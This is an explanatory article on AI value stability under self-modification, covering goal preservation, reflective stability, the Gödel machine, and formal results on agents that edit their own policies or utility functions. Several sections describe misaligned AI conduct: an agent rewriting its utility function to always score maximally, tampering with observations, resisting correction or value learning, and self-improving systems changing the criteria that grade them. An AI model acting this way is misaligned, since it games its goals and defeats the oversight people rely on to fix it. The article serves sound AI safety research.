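# Stability of an AI system's values and decision rules under self-modification

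## What does it mean for an AI's values to stay stable when it can change itself?

Some AI systems can change their own code, weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), instructions, memory, tools or goals, all of which govern their later behaviour. Any such change is a self-modification. The successor is the system that exists after the change, or a new system that the old one builds. A system's values are stable if its successor still pursues what it pursued. Whether the successor also chooses actions in the same way is a related question, because two systems with the same aims can choose different actions.

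### Agents, values and choices

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. Decision theorists use the word "agent" in roughly this sense. One of Omohundro's examples is an agent that loves books. Suppose it looks after 1,000 of them on the ground floor of a building that sometimes floods.

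An agent's utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers. For the book-loving agent, let the number be the count of books still intact at the end of the year. The agent believes there is a 90% chance of a dry year and a 10% chance of a flood. If it leaves the books where they are, all 1,000 will survive a dry year, but only 200 will survive a flood. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, so leaving the books has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 920. Carrying the books upstairs is certain to ruin 50 in handling, so its expected utility is 950.

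A decision rule turns beliefs and values into a choice, so two agents that value books in exactly the same way can act differently. A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, which here means carrying the books upstairs. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and with a threshold of 900 it could carry the books upstairs or take the other option.

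Much of the theory assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. The usual reason, which Omohundro gives, is a theorem from economics that goes back to John von Neumann. According to the theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, paying for every leg. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove such weaknesses in themselves. This prediction describes the limit of self-improvement, and a real system may be far from it.

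### What can change, and by what route

An agent's goals, decision rule, beliefs and skills can all change, and a change in any of them may alter its behaviour. If the book-loving agent learns that floods come only one year in fifty, the expected utility of leaving the books rises to 984, and a maximiser leaves them. If it then gets better at carrying and ruins only 5, the expected utility of taking them upstairs rises to 995, so it does that instead. Its behaviour has changed twice without any change in its values. Switching from maximising to satisficing would also leave its utility function unchanged. A new goal, however, would change its values. Omohundro imagines a malicious arsonist giving the agent the goal of burning books, after which it would work directly against what it used to want.

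An agent's values can also change without immediately changing its behaviour. An agent that had come to want the ground-floor shelves empty would also carry the books upstairs, and nobody could tell it from the original agent by watching that one decision.

Today's AI agents do not keep these parts separate. A typical agent is a large language model with a program around it that feeds it instructions, gives it tools and stores its notes. The simplest way for an agent to modify itself is to edit text, either by rewriting its standing instructions or by saving a note that it will read at the start of the next task. A note that floods are rare changes a belief, while a note that speed matters more than care works as a goal, and both may be in the same file. An agent can also rewrite the code of its tools, or the surrounding program that decides when to call the model and which answers to accept.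 Developers of self-improving agents repeat this process and keep the versions that score well.

Self-modification goes deepest when a model helps train a later model by writing training code, producing examples or grading answers. The later model's weights then differ from those of the first. Omohundro described the general difficulty in 2008. If designers leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, as they may at first, the system has to work out what its goals are before it can protect them.

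The question has also become practical in training. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from about 1% early in the year (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. The figure depends on Claude's own grading, since Claude models studied how staff and AI carried out a sample of tasks and other Claude models then rated the degree of automation (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", citing uncertainty about alignment. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again.

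### Reflectively consistent and reflectively stable

Now suppose the book-loving agent can replace its own program. A system is reflectively consistent if it would approve replacing itself with another system of the same kind. A property is reflectively stable if systems that have it approve only successors that also have it. The second condition is stronger, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, uses the satisficer to show the difference.

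The satisficer with a threshold of 900 would accept a successor with the same threshold and beliefs, because whatever that successor did would have an expected utility of at least 900. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent. But it would also accept a maximiser, which would carry the books upstairs for an expected utility of 950. Because the satisficer would accept a successor with a different decision rule, satisficing is not reflectively stable.

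The satisficer's rule does not favour either successor, and the outcome may depend on which one it happens to examine first. But satisficers tend to become maximisers more readily than the reverse. A maximiser that considers becoming a satisficer must account for the chance that the satisficer will leave the books downstairs, at 920, so it refuses unless satisficing brings some other gain. A designer who chose a satisficer for its moderation could have a maximiser after a single permitted change.

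The satisficer's goal is no more secure against change than its decision rule. It would accept as its successor the agent that wants empty shelves, because that agent also carries the books upstairs and 950 survive. If the successor would never face another decision, even a maximiser would have no reason to reject it. A maximiser's reason lies in later decisions, when an agent that wants empty shelves might burn any books that somebody puts back. Yudkowsky's example of a stable property is a utility function that counts only paperclips, because an agent that maximises paperclips builds only other paperclip maximisers. This is best read as a claim about ordinary circumstances, in which the successor will make many choices that nobody can list in advance.

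Yudkowsky defines stability as stability "in some regard", so a system can be stable in one respect and not in another. An online post, *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, describes a system that contains a search loop fixed at 100 rounds. Its designer has proved that a search of that length cannot turn up a malicious program able to take over the whole system. The system then raises the number of rounds to get better results, and the proof no longer applies, even though the system's goal may be unchanged. The post proposes starting with the best possible source code, which the system would have no reason to change. A reply to the post objects that a system may also keep its design because it wrongly concludes that the design is the best one, or because it never notices the alternative.

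A property can be stable without being good. An AI that keeps maximising paperclips as it modifies itself has stable values, but they are disastrous for everyone else. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the general case, in which an AI with one property may choose to keep it, while an AI with a rival property would choose to keep that one. For example, an AI that loves books and an AI that burns them would each approve successors like itself. Asking a system whether it endorses its own values therefore cannot settle whether they are the values its designers meant it to have.

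### The Gödel machine

The most complete early design for a system that changes itself under a strict rule is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts it off with a program in two parts. One part deals with the environment by any ordinary learning method that the designer supplies. The other part searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the starting program itself, proof searcher included. The axioms also contain the utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment to the end of the machine's life at time T:

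u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates pairs, each a candidate rewrite together with a candidate proof. The machine runs a rewrite only once it has proved that

u(make this rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is).

The right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, because leaving the program as it is means continuing to search. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best one available, relative to the axioms and the initial search method, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. The proof must also account for the rewrite's effects on every later rewrite, so the machine needs no separate supervisor to check changes to how it checks rewrites.

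The machine can rewrite any part of its program. It may add theorems to its axioms once it has derived them, or speed up the proof searcher. In an environment where mindless repetition earns the most reward, it may delete the searcher. It may also change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. The design therefore guarantees only that each change is good by the standard in force when the machine makes it, not that the machine's values stay stable. Whether the machine keeps its utility function depends on whether a replacement would score better under that function. This is the question of goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its present goals because keeping them helps to achieve them.

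Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed test, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any change that it can prove will not make things worse. This weakens stability more than it seems to, because the machine could then freely add or remove features that don't affect its utility, including features that its designers cared about but forgot to specify.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and logic would limit the improvements one could make. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine would have to pass over improvements whose worth it cannot prove. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who argues that humans could not do much about such cases either. With limited time and memory, the machine would miss more improvements, since a proof may exist but be too long to find.

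### The line of work on Friendly AI

Schmidhuber's concern was optimal problem solving. Yudkowsky approached self-modification out of concern for safety, beginning with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided the problem into three tasks: keeping a well-specified invariant (a property that does not change) in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something good for the AI to do, and finding a framework for the invariant that does not wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the first task "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and the last one hard. (The essay's phrase "consistent under reflection" is looser than the later definition, since it covers an AI that replaces itself with something else entirely.) A mailing-list message of January 2005, *Technical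 definitions of FAI*, added the requirements that the invariants belong to a class whose persistence can be proved and that the self-improving system prove its own adherence. Omohundro's 2008 talk shifted attention from what designers should build to what almost any sufficiently powerful system would do for its own reasons. The first task has proved harder than Yudkowsky expected in 2004. According to Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, work on tiling, the persistence of a set of properties through a chain of successors, met serious obstacles in Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove concerning its own proofs. Demski sketches results for agents that reason with probabilities instead.

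### Will, can and should

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims. One is a prediction that the values of self-modifying systems will stay fixed. Omohundro comes close to making it in a talk where he says that AIs will want to preserve their utility functions, with three exceptions that he mostly treats as odd cases. But an agent of modest skill could have every reason to protect its values and still lose them by accident. Omohundro warns in the same talk that a system might make a change that subtly alters its goals, and might then behave badly from then on, by the standards it had before the change.

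Another claim, about engineering, is that people can build systems whose values stay fixed, whether or not systems tend that way unaided. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the strongest form of this ambition, which is to guarantee that the AI's internal values survive a billion self-modifications in sequence. *AGI and Lock-in*, from the research group Forethought, makes a related argument about whole societies. It holds that advanced AI could make very long-lasting institutions feasible, though not necessarily likely, and treats whether people would want such institutions as a separate question.

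The remaining claim is that values should stay fixed, and neither of the other two supports it. Forethought counts stable institutions as a possible existential risk if their values are poorly chosen and too inflexible. Stability can also be harmful in a single AI system. If training has given the system a goal that its designers did not intend, a strong tendency to preserve goals makes the mistake harder to fix, and a technique for locking in values would preserve the unintended goal as well.

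## When does an agent that can rewrite its goals leave them alone?

An agent that can rewrite its goals usually has a reason not to, because it judges the change by its current goals, which are less likely to be achieved if it stops pursuing them. Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 talk. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls the tendency to keep current goals "goal-content integrity" and lists the conditions under which an agent may change them anyway.

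### The argument in premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent judges every option, including an edit to itself, by how far it expects the option to advance its present goals.
2. After an edit, the agent will pursue whatever goals the edit has given it.
3. An agent usually advances a goal less once it has stopped pursuing it.
4. The agent's goals make no difference to the outcome except through what the agent does.
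5. The agent knows all this and can foresee what a given edit would do.

The agent therefore expects a change of goals to set its present goals back, and it refuses the change.

In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. *Preference stability* argues that Gandhi would refuse because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he regards their deaths as bad. He would be content with the killings afterwards, but that doesn't affect his decision, because he judges the pill by the wishes he has before he takes it.

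The example depends on Gandhi knowing what the pill does. A less advanced agent might not understand which edits lead to which outcomes. According to *Preference stability*, it would want to improve itself without changing its preferences, but might be unable to find a way.

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, the ones an agent has for their own sake. Subgoals often change, as when the book-loving agent changed its plan after learning that floods were rare. Bostrom also considers goal-content integrity more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. A program that can make exact copies of itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as some copy pursues the same goals.

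An agent that can rewrite its goals tends to leave them alone, but not always. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, and in all of them the agent's goals matter in some way other than through its own actions.

An agent may have reason to change its goals when others can see them. It might add a desire for retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent itself, and then reveal the new goal to possible attackers. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. The book-loving agent could deter an arsonist this way and save more books than it would with its original utility function. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it. Others may also care directly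 about what the agent wants. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a very poor system that might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed.

Storing a utility function also takes memory, so an agent may delete a part that it never expects to use. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals. For example, if it wants to become an agent motivated by compassion, it could achieve that only by changing what motivates it. A note to *The Superintelligent Will* describes an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt a goal of helping those agents because doing so is evidence that they have adopted a goal of helping it. Bostrom points out that it could get the same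 result by acting at every moment as if it had the new goal.

In each of these cases, the agent changes its goals because the change scores well by its current goals. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the first premise, but they make it risky to predict from that premise alone that a particular system will never change its goals.

### A model in which every action also picks a successor

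Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At each time step the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. A utility function u scores each step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent's total is

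u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …

and it cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action two parts. One part affects the world. The other specifies the policy that will choose the next action or, in a second version of the model, the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent that always specifies its current policy never modifies itself. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a policy already specifies an action for every possible history. A chess program may therefore answer the same opening differently after a thousand games without changing its policy.

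In the model, the agent can make almost any edit at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the abilities of real systems because, if an agent with such powers leaves its goals alone, an agent with fewer opportunities should too.

An agent that is considering an edit has to evaluate a future in which its utility function and policy may both be different. It therefore matters which utility function judges that future, and which policy the agent expects to act in it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that handle this differently:

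- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and predicts as if its present policy would go on choosing the actions, whatever successor it has named.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts the actions that its successor will really choose.

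### Three agents and one edit

Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess by submitting its moves as text and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

As an example with invented numbers, let each time step be a whole game, with a win worth 1 and any other result worth 0, and let γ be 0.9. Without the edit, the program wins 60% of its games. After the edit, all moves are equally good by its new utility function, so it picks moves arbitrarily and wins 10%. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so each score is ten times the average utility of a game.

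| Agent | Utility function that judges | Policy expected to play | Score of the edit | Score of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | either | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ignorant | present | present | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | present | future | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, the realistic agent refuses, and the ignorant agent rates both options equally and could choose either. Any agent that makes the edit will win one game in ten, so the edit's true value under the original utility function is 1 in every row.

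Under the realistic rule, the program protects its utility function only insofar as that helps it win. Suppose the program has limited computing power, and another edit would speed up its analysis and raise its wins to 70%. That edit scores 7, so the program accepts it, even if the edit also replaces the utility function.

### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results extend beyond chess. Their Theorem 14 shows that for a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice in any environment. Utility at each step is at most 1, so the total discounted utility of any future is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the edit reaches that maximum whatever happens. Even a hedonistic agent that perfectly predicted its careless play would make the edit, because it would also predict that its new utility function would still return 1 when it lost.

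Afterwards such an agent might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switched it off. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, can create this incentive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in today's self-improving systems. If a system can revise the criteria used to evaluate it, a higher score may reflect changed criteria rather than better work. This can happen even if the system doesn't want a high score, as long as it keeps the versions that score well by a measure they have altered.

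Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives exactly the same score to two policies that act identically in the world but name different successors after a certain history. The agent calculates each score as if the policy under evaluation will choose every later action, so the successor's behaviour has no effect on the result. The model also assumes that edits do not affect percepts or utilities. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment, and so unable to change itself through its actions, will typically build an ignorant one.

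Theorem 16 is the reassuring one. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that function. The proof goes step by step:

1. Suppose the policy now in charge chooses optimally by the initial utility function.
2. Imagine that it names a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept.
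3. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this mistake lowers the expected score.
4. Doing the same thing in the world but naming the initial policy would have scored strictly higher.
5. The policy in charge was therefore not choosing optimally, which contradicts the supposition.

So the successor must be optimal too, and the same reasoning then applies to its own successor, and so on without end.

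Like Schmidhuber's relaxed test for the Gödel machine, the theorem allows edits that make no difference to the score. For example, the agent may replace its code with faster code that behaves the same way. But the designers may still object to an edit that is harmless by the initial utility function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of exploration. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally so that it discovers things it would otherwise miss. Random actions usually lower expected utility by the agent's present beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. For similar reasons, it may resist correction or stop a process meant to teach it its values.

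### What the result takes for granted

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what its edits do. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. A realistic rover would avoid the rock for the sake of its goals only if it knew what the collision would do to its program. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn the consequences of its edits, and might learn some of them by making the edits.

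Beliefs and utilities must also be independent of edits. What the agent observes, and how much utility it gets, may depend on what it does in the world but not on which policy or utility function it has named. This formalizes the premise that goals matter only through action, and it excludes the known exceptions. An arsonist who holds back after reading the agent's new utility function breaks the assumption, and so does a utility function that rewards the agent for becoming compassionate. The theorem therefore can't settle whether an agent among other agents would keep its goals. In practice, the assumption means that designers need not write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, which helps because a crude penalty might also block useful edits.

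The guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches. A successor might play absurdly in positions that arise only after moves it would never make. This does not make the agent do worse, but an engineer who set up such a position as a test could see behaviour that the theorem does not cover.

The theorem also does not cover tampering with what the agent observes. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software so that it reports wins. In a similar case from Omohundro's talk, a chess robot keeps its count of wins in an internal register. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing. Omohundro argues that this weakness disappears if the function rewards winning games in the world.

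### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard (2012) proved a weaker theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions*, four years before Everitt and colleagues. He had proposed a way to stop agents from deceiving themselves by manipulating their own observations, and wanted to know whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function and start deceiving itself. The theorem shows that if an optimal agent always names itself as its successor, no other successor is strictly better. A strictly better successor would have to do better after at least one possible observation, but the agent already picks the best option after every observation.

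Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program, and an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The last assumption matters most when comparing his result with that of Everitt and colleagues. In the chess example, the ignorant agent scores both options at 6, so under Hibbard's rule it keeps playing instead of modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement therefore also holds for ignorant agents, so it does not distinguish agents that understand their edits from agents that stay the same only because of how they break ties. Hibbard showed that some optimal policy makes no modifications. Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16 drops the strict-gain rule and shows that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. The second result is more useful for safety, since nobody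 can be sure which of several optimal policies a system will end up with.

Hibbard also explains why the theorem doesn't prevent the agent from improving its model of the environment. A forecast made with the old model can't show that a new one is more accurate, so the agent uses its history to judge accuracy, as part of ordinary learning. It can, however, evaluate a change to its utility function by forecasting the consequences.

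Hibbard restated the result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), explicitly for agents that have unlimited resources and are separate from their environment, neither of which is true of real agents.

### Small mistakes that grow

Theorem 16 might suggest that an almost perfect agent would do almost no harm by modifying itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this does not follow. They take over the model of Everitt and colleagues and give the agent four imperfections, most of them with a maximum size ε:

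- It may choose actions that are not quite the best, as long as it expects to lose no more than ε in discounted utility.
- Its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- Its beliefs may give an event a probability that is wrong by up to ε.
- It may discount the future more heavily than it should.

Only the first imperfection can make a self-modifying agent worse over time. At step t, the agent's expected future loss, compared with going back to its initial policy, can be as large as about

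min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The formula comes from discounting. At the first step, the agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's first choice is within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is there because an agent cannot lose more than the maximum possible utility.

With the chess example's discount factor of 0.9, the maximum is 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that, the possible loss grows by a ninth with every game. It reaches 0.29 at the 11th game, 0.91 at the 22nd, and the full 10 by the 45th.

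Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that loses about this much. In chess terms, a program that could win every game wins the first 44, naming a new successor each time, but the successor that takes over at the 45th loses every game from then on. Discounted to the start, those losses total only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the limit of 0.1. Heavier discounting allows this collapse sooner. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the error were still 1% of the maximum, the limit would rule it out until about the 460th game.

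If an agent never modifies itself and its choices are within 0.1 of the best in every situation, it will still be within 0.1 at the 45th game. A self-modifying agent has to meet that limit only at the start, when it heavily discounts its successors' mistakes, and the successors don't have to meet it. Anyone who cares only about discounted utility from the first step loses at most 0.1. But the decay is a real loss for designers who care just as much about the distant future and use a discount factor only because planning for it takes too much computation.

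The other three imperfections do not compound. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function keeps acting on it and will not replace it with one it judges worse. The error stays the same size, though the resulting loss can still be large. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, an error in the utility function can reduce utility by up to 0.2 out of 10. For an error of the same size in the agent's beliefs, the upper bound on the loss is about 1.65, which is at most twice the true worst case.

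When ε is zero, the formula reduces to the result for realistic agents, except that Tětek and colleagues prove only that later policies do as well as the first one with probability 1. They remark that counterexamples to the unqualified statement are easy to find. The two versions agree if the agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. Their model also leaves out any people who might notice the decline and correct it. They suspect, but have not proved, that more realistic kinds of error would lead to the same exponential pattern in the long run. The worst cases they have proved still rule out a general guarantee for nearly rational agents of this kind.

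In this model, knowing how imperfect it is would not necessarily make the agent more cautious about changing itself, because its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying whether agents would be more reluctant to modify themselves if they could reason about their own limits more precisely than they could predict the rest of their future.

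## Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goals because it scores every edit by the utility function it has before the edit. They define the agent that way, so their theorem doesn't establish that a rational agent has to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They dispute the goal-preservation part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources, surviving and keeping their goals.

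### The timing problem

In one of their examples, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she leaves the button alone, the goal will be gone by morning. She paints all day, doesn't press it, and never finishes the wall. The argument that she was never irrational has four steps:

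1. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take a means that one of its goals requires.
2. On the first day, Marian has the goal and does the painting it requires.
3. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time does she have the goal and fail to take the means to it.

The first step relies on what Southan and colleagues call means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end. Ends-rationality is choosing the ends based on reasons. An ends-rational agent might have good reason to drop a poor goal, though it might be wrong to drop a worthwhile one. Believers in instrumental convergence can't easily appeal to ends-rationality, because they usually also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals might be. Their prediction that agents will keep their goals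 therefore has to follow from means-rationality alone.

Some of the intuitive support for goal preservation comes from considerations that may not apply to an AI. Gandhi may refuse a pill that would make him want to murder partly because he believes murder is wrong, which is a reason to refuse even apart from his goals. People who give up a goal may also be less happy afterwards. An AI might have no moral beliefs and no well-being, and the convergence thesis is supposed to cover that AI too.

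Southan and colleagues concede that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping goals is normally rational. They deny only that dropping a goal is irrational. They don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and a system might keep them for other reasons, such as code that prevents it from changing them.

### Which goals count against their own removal

An obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day. She still wanted a blue wall when she decided not to press the button, and she had to press it to get one. On the orthodox view in decision theory, as Gallow describes it in *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent making choices in stages first works out what its future self will do and then takes that for granted in deciding what to do now. Marian can predict that she won't paint tomorrow unless she presses the button, so on this view she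 should press it.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of a means one will need later, as Marian would if she threw away the paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the agent has given up the goal.

The exception is hard to defend for a goal like Marian's. Throwing away the paint and letting the goal lapse would both leave the wall unfinished, and she can foresee this on the first day. If she wants the wall to be blue, she has the same reason to avoid both. The exception makes sense only if her goal is a blue wall on condition that she still wants one tomorrow.

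Some philosophers hold a "wide-scope" view of means-rationality, on which rationality forbids only having an end while neglecting the means, so an agent can comply by giving up the end. But Marian still has to choose between giving up her goal and taking the means to it, and on the first day the goal gives her a reason to choose painting.

Much therefore depends on what exactly a goal is about. Suppose the wall measures 20 square metres, Marian paints 10 a day, and pressing the button takes no time. Three different goals would score her options like this:

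| What the goal counts | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Square metres painted by the end of the second day (more is better) | 20 | 10 |
| Square metres painted today (more is better) | 10 | 10 |
| Failures at a goal she has at the time (fewer is better) | 0 | 0 |

She has a reason to press the button only if her goal is a finished wall. If she cares only about today's painting, she has no reason to preserve the goal and would not press the button if it took even a minute. If she cares only about not failing at whatever goals she has at the time, pressing it is slightly risky, because rain on the second day could make her fail. In that case, she would do best to have no goals or very easy ones, much like the hedonistic agent that rewrites its utility function to return 1.

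The usual examples in this debate are agents that care about the future. A paperclip maximiser counts all the paperclips there will ever be, including those made or lost after it stops caring about them, so the timing problem gives it no reason to be indifferent to a change of goals. Even an agent that looks only two steps ahead has some reason to keep its goal, since a new goal could lead it to choose a second step that is worse by its current goal.

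People seem to have some goals they would want to keep and others they would gladly lose. In a discussion of *To what degree do we have goals*, one participant would refuse to press a button that removed a desire for peace on earth, but would press one that removed a craving for heroin "and then consider the problem solved". Southan and colleagues are right that having a goal does not by itself commit an agent to keeping it. But a goal about how the world turns out does give the agent a reason to keep it, and these are the goals that worry people who write about AI risk.

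### Irrational over two days

The timing argument also assumes that if Marian was irrational, there must have been a moment when she was. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption. He holds that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, because people pursue ends over stretches of time (discussed in Andreou 2023). *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of baking a cake, which takes a while and leaves gaps in which the baker does other things. No single gap has to ruin the cake, but a baker who keeps extending the gaps will never finish it.

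This weakens the step from "at no moment" to "not at all", but it doesn't show that Marian was irrational. Unlike the distracted baker, who wants the cake all along, Marian stops wanting the blue wall. A requirement that covered her case would have to make people finish what they once set out to do, which might make anyone who changed careers irrational. The delay objection is the better reply, because it relies only on what Marian wanted when she made her choice.

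### A tendency is enough for a prediction

Even if rational agents are free to drop their goals, they may seldom do it, just as most people take the shorter way home although taking the longer one isn't irrational. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this weaker sense of convergence, in which calling power a convergent goal means that agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek it, at least if they are instrumentally rational. Southan and colleagues describe their target as the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Showing that rationality doesn't require goal preservation is not enough to refute that claim, especially since they concede that keeping a goal usually helps.

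Still, a useful thing is not always worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help with many of a person's ends, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much time and they might fail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's final goals but not with all of them taken together. The same applies to keeping a goal. An agent that wants to protect books and save electricity might do better overall by dropping the first goal if protecting books uses a lot of electricity and the agent cares more about saving it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, for example, one has to specify what that likelihood is compared with.

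Gallow tests for a tendency by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A desire function gives each possible way the world could turn out a number, higher the better it satisfies Sia. Gallow treats these numbers as if someone had drawn them at random, and makes three main assumptions:

- Before learning anything about Sia, we expect every outcome to satisfy it equally well.
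- An outcome is as likely to be better than this expected value by a given amount as to be worse by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

In Gallow's weak sense, an option is convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than a random chooser would be. Gallow's assumptions imply no such bias in a single decision between two options, because Sia is equally likely to prefer either. A bias towards keeping desires can appear only when Sia has later choices to make.

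In Gallow's example, Sia first either keeps its desires or changes them, and then chooses between prizes *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will certainly choose *a*. If Sia cares only about the prize, then half the time it prefers *a* and doesn't mind whether it changes its desires. The other half of the time it prefers *b* and keeps its desires. It has no reason to change them in either case.

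Sia might also care about whether its desires change, so that getting *a* with new desires counts as a different outcome from getting *a* with the old ones. Changing its desires then leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets Sia choose the better of two. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. Sia changes its desires in the remaining third of cases, where it most values getting *a* with new desires. If Sia could choose from ten prizes after keeping its desires, and changing them still led to only one foreseeable outcome, the probability would rise to 10/11.

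These numbers depend on how the decision is structured. Gallow says that Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them "in a great many decisions", but doesn't estimate how often a superintelligence would face such decisions. Of the five convergent goals that Bostrom lists, Gallow finds keeping one's desires the most plausible, and finds no bias towards the others. Gallow thinks the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's further conclusion that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe.

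The random draw is also a questionable model of a real AI system. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument but thinks it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a similar result about avoiding shutdown, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. Similarly, the 2/3 figure describes a set of imaginary agents, not the chance that a particular trained system will keep its goals.

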